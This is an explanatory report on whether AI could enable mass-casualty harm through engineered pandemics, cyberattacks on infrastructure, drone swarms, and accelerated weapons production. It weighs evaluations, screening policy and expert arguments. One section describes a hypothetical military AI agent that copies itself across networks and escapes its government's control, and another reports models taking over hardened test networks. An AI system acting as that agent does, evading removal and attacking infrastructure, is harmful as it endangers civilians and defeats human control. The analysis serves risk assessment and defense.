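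In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company says it cannot be fully confident whether a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it applies the safeguards as a precaution. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but "not negligible". OpenAI took a similar precaution when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

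Anthropic's biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring subjects. A score of 4 would mean it matched a world-leading expert, and no expert has yet rated a model that highly. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero, which shows how much these scores depend on the rater. The experts generally used a version without safeguards, so their scores describe what the model can do rather than what the public could get from it.

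The card for Mythos 5, an earlier model, is more worrying. In it, Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Trials with novices reveal almost nothing about this danger. METR also wants trials with teams of experts, but notes that experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

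The most recent results are slightly higher again. In November 2026, teams using Mythos 5.2 had 16 hours to produce research reports, and graders thought the same work would have taken 15 working days without it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The comparable figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards closely, agrees that the model has not reached CB-2. But he complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would count as reaching it, and he doubts that this kind of test would detect when a model does.

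The most extreme concern about new organisms is mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules. Existing organisms might be unable to break it down or stop it from spreading. Scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades, and Amodei fears that an AI far more capable than today's could shorten that time.

### How many people would try

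Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument, which he rarely hears, is that few people may want to carry out such an attack even if they can. Violent loners tend to be impulsive, and most lack the patience for months of careful work. A contagious disease might infect the attacker and cannot be aimed at a particular enemy. It also doesn't fit the military fantasies that attract many mass killers.

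This objection has some historical support. Even people willing to use a biological weapon may have no interest in causing a pandemic. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating restaurant salad bars, but nobody died. They were trying to keep voters at home during a local election.

Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and some terrorists are patient and organized, as the September 2001 hijackers were. Even an extremely rare motive has to arise only once. He says he would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but thinks the risk is serious when added up over millions of people and several years.

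Most people who could cause a pandemic with AI would never consider it, so the risk comes from the few who would. Aum Shinrikyo is the most troubling precedent because it had money, patience and a wish to kill on a large scale, and lacked mainly the competence. Research so far measures how much AI helps people who try, but provides very little evidence about how many people will try.

### Which factor matters most

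This example applies the formula for expected harm to invented numbers for a ten-year period. In the starting case, five groups try to cause a pandemic, each has a one in 50,000 chance of succeeding, and a success kills 10 million people. The expected harm is 5 × 0.00002 × 10,000,000, or 1,000 deaths. The table changes one factor at a time.

| Factor | Low value | Expected deaths | High value | Expected deaths |
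|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 | 200 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Deaths from a success | 1 million | 100 | 50 million | 5,000 |

The chance of success has the largest effect because people know least about it. Reasonable people's estimates of it could differ a thousandfold, whereas the other two factors vary fiftyfold here.

Small amounts of uplift would add few expected deaths. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 would raise the starting figure from 1,000 deaths to 1,400, and a tripling would raise it to 3,000. For the expected harm from deliberate pandemics to be comparable with that of a world war, AI would have to multiply the chance of success by hundreds or thousands, lead many more people to try, or both. The two are connected, since people are more likely to attempt something they expect to work. With 50 attempts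 in a decade, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success, the expected harm is 500,000 deaths. There would be about a 95 percent chance that every attempt failed, and about a 5 percent chance of at least one pandemic that killed 10 million people.

Uplift could also compound across the stages of an attack. If an attack had five independent stages and AI made each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole attack would be 1.4⁵, or about 5.4, times as likely to succeed. Active Site's trial showed no sign of this, since the estimated uplift for its three core tasks together was only about 1.3-fold. Multiplication also helps defenders, because an attacker has to get through every stage. A defense that stops nine in ten attempts at a single stage cuts the expected harm by nine tenths, which would more than offset a tripling of that harm by AI.

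### Screening DNA orders

The purchase of genetic material is the stage that has received the most attention. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check whether an order matches something dangerous and whether the customer is genuine. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to stop attacks at the point of harm depends heavily on these checks, which have been unreliable in practice. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order containing genetic material from a dangerous virus.

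American suppliers began screening voluntarily in the mid-2000s (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In April 2024 the government told scientists with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screened. A year later, a presidential order required agencies to revise or replace those rules, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies.

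The replacement policy came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that it is considerably stricter. Suppliers must use screening software that a federal standards agency has tested, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA in a laboratory must block any job the software has not approved. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

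It applies only to people who receive federal research money. It could cover someone like Ivins, who worked in a government laboratory, but a terrorist group would not apply for a grant. Many suppliers will probably screen all their customers once they have a screening system, but a company that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for one and can undercut competitors that do.

Mandatory screening of DNA orders has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make DNA, signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have introduced a bill that would cover every supplier selling to American customers and require tests of them with mock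 orders, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. As of mid-November, Congress had not passed this or any similar bill.

American law would not bind foreign suppliers selling outside the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, reports similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and thinks access to the American market could push suppliers in other countries to screen. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to be screening both orders and customers by 2030. That target would still leave up to a fifth of suppliers without full checks, so they also want to keep attackers from finding out which ones those are. Their organization, Sentinel Bio, helped fund Active Site's trial.

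AI could help attackers disguise an order, but screening is improving too. Horvitz (2026) found in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that recently upgraded software performed well against AI-altered material, but warned that defenders will need new methods as AI advances. According to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, Google DeepMind has shown that designers could put a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins to help suppliers trace them. This would help only with proteins made using software whose makers choose to include the mark.

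### Safeguards on models, and defenses after an outbreak

AI companies can also stop their models from helping. Anthropic runs a separate program that checks for weapons-related biology and blocks it. Amodei says these checks account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models, and he worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money. METR advises companies to build such safeguards before a trial proves them necessary, because they take months to develop.

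Blocking too many requests also hinders legitimate users, since most people who ask about biology are students, doctors or researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests, to reduce false alarms, while still blocking the most sensitive work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Anthropic now sells Fable to everyone and offers Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, to organizations it has vetted.

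The safeguards at leading companies do not restrain a model that anyone can download. If the three-month gap that Raschka calculated for general ability also holds for biology, these safeguards delay the spread of a dangerous ability only by months. The delay is useful mainly if governments use it to build defenses that do not depend on the model, such as screening.

If an attack succeeded anyway, the death toll would depend on how quickly people noticed and responded. Amodei favors routine monitoring for new diseases, equipment that disinfects indoor air, better masks and faster vaccines. He has limited hopes for them, because a disease spreads on its own, while vaccines have to reach huge numbers of people in time. Air disinfection is a partial exception, since equipment already installed would slow an outbreak before anyone had identified the disease. These measures would also work against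 natural pandemics, so they would be worth having even if AI gave attackers very little help.

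## Whether cyberattacks and drones could kill as many as a major war

AI could choose the targets of a cyberattack or drone strike and carry out the attack itself, whereas in a deliberate pandemic it would help people obtain the pathogen that does the killing. Cyberattacks have done enormous economic damage but caused very few known deaths. Drones, mostly piloted by humans, have killed many thousands of soldiers in Ukraine.

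### Expensive cyberattacks with few deaths

In June 2017 the Russian military released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". It caused about $10 billion of damage, including $870 million to the drug company Merck and $300 million to the shipping company Maersk, but no confirmed deaths.

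Cyberattacks on health care have been linked to deaths. In 2024 criminals disabled a company that processes blood tests for several London hospitals, and one hospital trust later said that a delayed result had contributed to a patient's death. American health economists compared death rates in hospitals before and during ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock computers and demand payment. They estimated that these attacks killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021.

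Cyberattacks kill few people partly because most attackers want money or secrets, and partly because people can often work without computers for a while. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within about six hours.

Russia's later choices also suggest that hacking is a weak way to destroy a power grid. Since the autumn of 2022, Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid mainly with missiles and explosive drones, which break equipment that engineers have to replace. The blackouts have caused great hardship, but repair crews, generators and imported electricity have prevented a general collapse.

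### How a long failure of basic services kills

Most other services depend on electricity. People who need ventilators at home are in danger within hours of a blackout. Water pumps and sewage works stop once their backup power runs out. Hospitals have generators, but many store only a few days' fuel, and the pumps that would supply more also need electricity. After that, people die from cold or heat, dirty water, missed dialysis and spoiled medicines. If trucks cannot refuel, food runs short.

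In February 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, some for several days. The state counted 246 deaths, and some independent estimates are around 700. Hurricane Maria cut off electricity across Puerto Rico in September 2017, in some places for most of a year. Researchers commissioned by the island's government estimated 2,975 excess deaths in about the first five months, or about 0.09 percent of the population.

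Iraq fared worse in 1991, when American and allied bombing destroyed most of the country's electricity supply and water treatment failed as a result. The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte estimated that the war killed about 3,500 civilians directly and that another 111,000 people, roughly 0.6 percent of the population, died afterwards from its effects on health. Sanctions and a civil uprising contributed to those later deaths, and the data were poor.

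Applying these two death rates to larger populations gives a rough idea of what a long failure might do.

| Death rate | United States (340 million people) | Whole world (8.2 billion people) |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, 0.09% | 310,000 | 7.4 million |
| Iraq, 0.6% | 2 million | 49 million |

The higher worldwide figure lies between the tolls of the two world wars, but it assumes that services fail everywhere for months. The lower one is well below the roughly 20 million deaths of the First World War. A failure in one large country would more likely kill hundreds of thousands or a few million. These rates could still be too low, because Puerto Rico received outside help, and nobody could provide it if every country had lost power. In 2008 the chairman of an American commission on attacks against the grid said a nationwide failure could plausibly kill 90 percent of Americans within a year.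 That number came from a novel, and the commission published no calculation for it.

How quickly a power grid recovers from a cyberattack depends mostly on whether the attack destroys equipment. In April 2025 a technical fault shut down the grids of Spain and Portugal, and operators restored almost all supply by the next morning because little was broken. Large transformers are hard to replace, since each can weigh hundreds of tons, manufacturers build them to order, and delivery often takes more than two years. Hackers can damage machinery through software, as American engineers showed in 2007 when they wrecked a large generator in a test. To cause a failure lasting months, attackers would have to do this to hundreds of machines of different designs before operators disconnected the rest.

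### What the strongest models can do

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on AISI's simulated network of a small, weakly defended company. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder, but failed a separate simulation of the control systems that run power plants and factories. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos later solved that simulation, also in three of ten attempts.

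AISI then spent five months building a much better defended network called Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both newer models as "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of cyber capability.

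Real networks would be harder to attack in some ways and easier in others. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats: OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The network was also small. But it had no real users, whose mistakes attackers can exploit, and most organizations have old equipment that is less secure than Zero Energy.

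The models' goal was to control a company's computers, and killing people would take much more. An attacker who wanted to cause a deadly blackout would also have to reach the machinery, understand it and damage it beyond quick repair. Wilson (2026) explains in *The AI cyber threat is already here* that attacks on industrial equipment have traditionally taken specialists months of expensive planning. The United States and Israel spent years preparing to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges with the Stuxnet program, and built a physical copy of the equipment for practice.

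AI may shorten that planning. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test in which the cybersecurity company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three of the ten produced a working plan in about 90 percent of attempts. Among models that anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2 percent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 percent. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results hard to check, and a plan that looks complete may fail against real equipment. But the models had only simple software to guide them, and Frenos thinks better software would have raised their scores.

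The damage so far has been much smaller than these tests might suggest. In 2026 hackers compromised control systems at American water utilities and turned up the temperature in hundreds of European supermarket freezers. Wilson reports that Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, tracked 7,500 extortion attacks in the first nine months of the year, more than in all of 2025. The company found that AI had not run any of them automatically, though some attackers may have used it as an aid. Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, says the threat is "not as bad as people want to imagine", but worse than most people realize.

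### Military agents that copy themselves

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that an autonomous cyberweapon could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. Dubber and Lazar expect governments to build AI agents that can attack electricity, water and fuel supplies, because threatening mass civilian deaths is a powerful means of coercion. A small country might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. Rivalry would push governments to deploy such agents before testing them properly, and a government might then lose control of one.

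Dubber and Lazar think runaway software is more dangerous than a runaway robot. A runaway armed vehicle soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs. An AI agent that copied itself to computers around the world would need none of these, and defenders could not be sure that they had found every copy. NotPetya and WannaCry, a North Korean program that spread a month earlier, together did more than $14 billion of damage, even though neither could adapt to what it encountered.

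They answer three objections. The first is that AI agents break down in unfamiliar situations, but computer networks follow published rules and are easier for software to interpret than a battlefield. The second is that large models might be detected when they copy themselves, but thieves have stolen hundreds of gigabytes from major companies without being detected in time. The third is that an international ban might prevent such attacks, but a ban would be hard to verify, and criminals would ignore it.

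Dubber and Lazar's first answer has become stronger since they wrote. In 2025 they considered an agent's ability to finish an operation by itself the weakest part of their case, but the Zero Energy results show that models can now do this on at least one well-defended network. The argument about copying is weaker. The best models need expensive specialized processors, so most computers could not run a copy, and Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that splitting a model among many ordinary machines would make it slow.

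Dubber and Lazar give no estimate of deaths. They place the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which killed about 230,000 people, near the lower end of what they call a catastrophe. By the rough calculation above, a failure of services across the whole United States that lasted as long as Puerto Rico's would kill more people than that. An agent that is hard to remove from the internet could keep attacking for years, but it could do little to a water plant that its operators had disconnected and were running by hand. They therefore recommend manual controls, paper records and separation between networks. Many operators lack these because they cost money and seemed unnecessary.

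### Attackers and defenders with the same models

An AI model that can find a flaw in software can usually help repair it. In November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. If defenders get the best models first, they can fix many flaws before attackers find them.

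Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more. Attackers can let an AI agent try things and accept that it will sometimes break something, but a hospital can't take that risk on its own network. Software repairs can also do damage. American officials blamed rushed updates for failures in November 2026 that grounded all US air traffic and cut off Microsoft email in 70 countries. Updating is even harder for water and power companies, because they may have to interrupt an essential service to do it and some can't afford the staff.

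Attackers seem to be catching up with defenders. In September 2026, officials had seen no increase in attacks to match the record number of repairs. By late November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). These attacks used only familiar weaknesses, so ordinary precautions would have stopped many of them. The agency also expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*).

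More attacks would not necessarily mean many more deaths. AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, according to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), and most of them want money. The governments that could cause a long blackout in an enemy country have mostly refrained outside wartime, probably because they expect retaliation. A cyberattack that killed as many people as a world war would therefore probably be part of a major war already under way, or be carried out by an AI system that nobody controlled.

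### Drones in the Russia-Ukraine war

Drones have already killed many people in the war in Ukraine. The Ukrainian lawmaker Roman Kostenko said in March 2025 that they caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Most of these drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers by video link into a soldier or vehicle. Artillery caused most casualties earlier in the war, as it did in the First World War.

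Drone production has grown rapidly. Ukraine's defense ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million small explosive drones in 2025, for roughly $600 each. In June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine's factories could make more than 8 million drones of all types a year if they had the money. President Vladimir Putin said Russia's forces had received about 1.5 million drones in 2024.

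Killing one soldier takes many drones. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in January 2026 that about 415,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in 2025. If a quarter of them died and drones caused 70 percent of those deaths, drones killed about 73,000 Russians. If Ukraine used 3 million attack drones that year, it used about 41 for each death. These assumptions are rough, and many of the drones were aimed at vehicles, but the ratio shows how much jamming, bad weather, missed targets and shelter reduce a drone's effect.

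These short-range drones have killed far fewer civilians. The UN human rights mission in Ukraine counted 395 such deaths from February 2022 to April 2025. That count is a poor guide to how many people drones could kill in a crowded city, because most people had left the areas within range and both armies mainly used the drones against soldiers.

Most drones in the war in Ukraine have only limited autonomy. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone just before impact, so some models have software that keeps following a target after the pilot has selected it. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Ukraine ordered about 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, well under 1 percent of its drone purchases, though their use has since spread.

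Weapons that find their own targets also exist. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2017 survey that found 49 deployed weapon systems able to attack without an operator. Many were defensive guns or missiles that shoot at anything approaching a ship or base. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish drone had hunted retreating soldiers in Libya without a human pilot, but it is unclear whether it did.

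### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

A pilot in Ukraine usually controls one drone at a time. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and attacked several air bases, and Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot. At that ratio, an attack with a million drones would need a million trained people, about as many as serve in Ukraine's armed forces.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that autonomy would remove this limit. If a weapon needs no supervision, a few people can launch as many as they can buy, so the number of deaths depends on money rather than on how many soldiers will obey. Russell therefore considers such weapons potential weapons of mass destruction. They would also leave buildings intact, and an attacker could program them to kill only people of a certain age, sex or ethnic group.

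The security analyst Zachary Kallenborn reached a similar conclusion in 2020 about armed, fully autonomous swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with one another). One of his reasons is almost the opposite of Russell's. Kallenborn doubts that a swarm could reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers, so a large one would kill indiscriminately. He thinks swarms could do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but does not expect them to match large nuclear weapons. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) find a "strong case" for classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction, and add that they would be safer to transport and harder to detect than most such weapons. The 117 drones in the trucks are evidence for both points.

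Under American criminal law, a single drone carrying a grenade probably already counts as a weapon of mass destruction. The United Nations definition is stricter, because it requires a new weapon to have effects comparable to those of the atomic bomb or another weapon on its list. A drone swarm that killed 100,000 people would leave their city standing, as would poison gas or a pathogen, which are both on the list. Swarms would therefore have a good claim to be included if they could kill that many people. Nobody has yet shown that they can. In 2024 a Chinese company flew more than 10,000 drones at once from a single computer, but they followed planned routes for a light show and did not have to find targets.

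### Whether newer production figures change the comparison

Maas and colleagues examined whether drone swarms could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world. They concluded, based on cost and production, that this was unlikely in the near term, and described swarms as "still uncompetitive with extant systems for mass destruction". They were much more worried about AI's effect on decisions to use nuclear weapons.

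The cost estimate starts from one by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who supposed that a small lethal drone might cost $100, that half would kill someone, and that transport would double the price. Each death would then take two drones, which would cost $200, or $400 with transport, so 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. The table extends this calculation to a million deaths and adds Ukrainian prices and results.

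| Assumptions | Drones per death | Price of each | Drones for a million deaths | Cost, with transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's | 2 | $100 | 2 million | $400 million |
| Ukrainian price | 2 | $600 | 2 million | $2.4 billion |
| Ukrainian price and results | 41 | $600 | 41 million | $49 billion |

Maas and colleagues estimate that an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs $48.5 million. If each warhead killed half a million people, as in Xia and colleagues' famine study, a single missile could kill more than a million. Even under Aguirre's assumptions, the drones would cost about eight times as much. A government that already has nuclear weapons would gain little by choosing drones for mass killing.

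The result may be different for a government without nuclear weapons. The price of a missile does not include the reactors, enrichment plants and years of research that a new nuclear program needs, and other countries might bomb those facilities before the program was finished. Such a government could buy drone parts from ordinary electronics suppliers. At $2.4 billion, a swarm able to kill a million people would cost less than many countries spend on their armed forces in a year.

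The 2023 chapter is out of date on drone production. It cited a 2019 forecast by the defense publisher Janes that buyers worldwide would acquire about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Ukraine's production target for 2025 averages more than 12,000 drones a day. Janes was presumably counting much larger aircraft, but small explosive drones are closer to the weapons that worry Russell and Kallenborn. If killing one person takes two drones, as Aguirre assumes, Ukraine's 2025 target would be enough to kill more than 2 million people.

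Maas and colleagues anticipated this possibility. They noted that people bought about 5 million consumer drones in 2020, and that attacks on the scale they considered might become possible if all the factories making those drones made weapons instead. Factory capacity no longer seems to be the main limit on an attack that kills a million people. To kill 60 million, the low estimate for the Second World War, an attacker would need 120 million drones on Aguirre's assumption, or nearly 27 years of production at Ukraine's 2025 target. At the wartime rate of 41 drones per death, the attacker would need about 2.5 billion.

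The remaining obstacles are delivery and defense. Small drones fly for perhaps half an hour, so someone has to bring them close to the victims. People can go indoors once an attack begins, and armies now use nets, jammers and drones that ram other drones, but autonomous drones resist jamming because they don't need a radio link. Cities have far less protection than soldiers at the front, so the first large attack on a city might be more successful than Ukraine's results suggest. Later attacks would probably be less successful.

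### One drone for every person

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse wrote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. They were describing what might become possible if AI compressed many decades of technological progress into a few years.

The claim about space is correct. A hangar 100 meters long, 100 meters wide and 25 meters high holds 250,000 cubic meters, or about 30 cubic centimeters (two tablespoons) for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. That is ample for an insect-sized machine.

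Storage space has rarely limited mass killing. Factories are thought to make more than 10 billion bullets a year, more than one for each person, but most never hit anyone because somebody has to carry a gun to the victim, aim it and be willing to fire. MacAskill and Moorhouse could reply that their drones would do this themselves, as in Russell's argument. In that case, whether such a small drone could find and kill a particular person matters much more than the size of the hangar needed to store them all.

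Swarms of tiny drones that could kill as many people as a major war do not exist yet. The latest version of the Black Hornet, one of the smallest drones in military use, weighs about 70 grams, flies for around half an hour and carries only cameras. Maas and colleagues doubt that even smaller drones could do much beyond reconnaissance, because they would have so little room for batteries, computers or a weapon. A drone with a range of a few kilometers could reach only people near its hangar, so an attacker would have to secretly spread billions of drones across every country.

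Cost and production would be the other obstacles. At $100 each, 8.2 billion drones would cost $820 billion, somewhat less than the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. At the production rate Ukraine targeted for 2025, making them would take about 1,800 years. Production could be far faster if robots built the factories. Without a change like that, the hangar is a useful illustration of how small weapons might become, but not a forecast of what anyone could do soon.

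A government might find it much easier to use drones against its own people than against another country. It would already control the territory, so it would not have to cross a border or defeat an air force, and it could identify victims from its records. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, at least half a million people were murdered in about 100 days, many with machetes. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the killing. A government with autonomous drones would need far fewer people to agree to help. Maas and colleagues allow that genocide and mass repression may be exceptions to their conclusion, and neither would require drones to be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

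## Whether AI would speed up the invention and production of weapons

Today's drones and hacking tools could not easily kill as many people as a major war. Some researchers expect AI to do far more damage by helping people invent deadlier weapons and build them in much larger numbers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the power of the world's explosives grew about ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, because governments invented nuclear weapons and then mass-produced them. They think AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. At that pace, the first atomic test would have come about eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission, instead of six and a half years.

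Deaths did not grow with explosive power, because nearly all of the increase in power came from nuclear weapons that governments built after 1945 and have never used in war. The increase also depended on a few discoveries about the energy in atomic nuclei. Another century of research would produce many discoveries, but perhaps none that made weapons so much more powerful.

### A century of progress in ten years

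MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from economics that relates technological progress to research:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

- A is the level of technology. Economists measure it by productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and equipment.
- S is research effort, or the effective number of researchers.
- α (alpha) is a constant that sets the scale.
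- λ (lambda) reflects how well researchers work in parallel. At the value of 0.75 used here, doubling research effort speeds up progress by only about 68 percent, because people duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. At 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts the progress from the same effort by about 80 percent.

The values λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 come from a study of 1930 to 2015 by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Progress is steady when extra researchers make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which happens when λ times the growth of research effort equals β times the growth of technology. Research effort has grown by about 4 percent a year, so technology should improve by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 percent a year.

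Making a century of progress in a decade means progressing ten times as fast. Research effort would have to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to reach that speed at once. It would then have to grow by 40 percent a year to keep up the pace as ideas became harder to find, which multiplies it by 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, over the decade. The total increase would be about 620-fold. Without the initial jump, effort would have to double roughly every year, for a total increase of about a thousandfold.

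The number of human researchers could not grow nearly that fast, but the amount of research AI can do might. MacAskill and Moorhouse start their projection at the point where AI does as much research as all human scientists, which they expect within two decades and possibly much sooner. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer increase the computing power used to train models, but better algorithms still let the same computers do 2.5 times as much work each year, and the number of computers running AI doubles each year. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress. In their aggressive scenario, AI also improves its own software, and effort grows 25-fold a year.

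These figures describe average progress across the whole economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. This makes their general forecast more plausible but less informative about weapons. A century of progress in software might bring little new in explosives or rockets, so the forecast does not imply another ten-thousandfold increase in destructive power.

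### Factories that build more factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect what they call an industrial explosion. Today a company that doubles its machines needs more people to run them, so the supply of workers limits its growth. If AI-controlled robots could do nearly all physical work, factories could make the robots, machine tools and power stations for more factories, which could then do the same. In one of their examples, an automated factory takes two years to build another like itself, and owners use three-quarters of their factories to build more. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years.

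In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, projected even faster growth without assuming any new technology except AI able to do human work. He used 2017 US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, but a fully automated economy could put nearly all of its output into expansion, so its output could double roughly every year. If it reinvested only half, doubling would take 20 months. Growth would start more slowly because few suitable robots exist yet. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time.

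A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), liked the analysis but thought it showed only that an industrial explosion is possible, not that it is likely. Binder responds to such doubts that someone would probably try it, because if one country banned the robots, another could become vastly richer by allowing them.

Current production gives a better idea of the first few years. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The world's supply of precision gears could support only about 500,000 a year. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by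 the end of 2030, or 5 to 10 million if suppliers expanded aggressively. Even 10 million is small compared with a world workforce of more than 3 billion people. The estimates leave out robots that build other robots, so they do not rule out an industrial explosion later.

Drones would be easier to scale up. Denain and Rivière think annual production could rise from about 16 million in 2025 to between 100 and 200 million by the end of 2030. That would roughly match the 120 million drones needed to kill 60 million people on Aguirre's generous assumption, if an attacker could deliver them.

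Governments have also expanded arms production quickly without robots. American output of fighter planes grew by 25 percent a year before the country mobilized for the Second World War, and 2.8-fold a year once it did. The United States and Europe barely increased artillery shell production before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, then increased it by about 70 percent a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an economy many times larger could build a nuclear arsenal many times larger. They are more optimistic than Xia and colleagues in doubting that today's arsenals would cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but they think much bigger arsenals would make one far more likely.

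However, nuclear arsenals are now limited by how many warheads governments choose to have, not by a shortage of factories. The American stockpile grew by more than 6,000 warheads in 1960 alone, when the country's economy was less than a sixth of its present size. Since the mid-1980s the world economy has more than doubled, while the number of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths. Governments cut their arsenals because the Cold War ended, they signed treaties, and they had more warheads than they needed.

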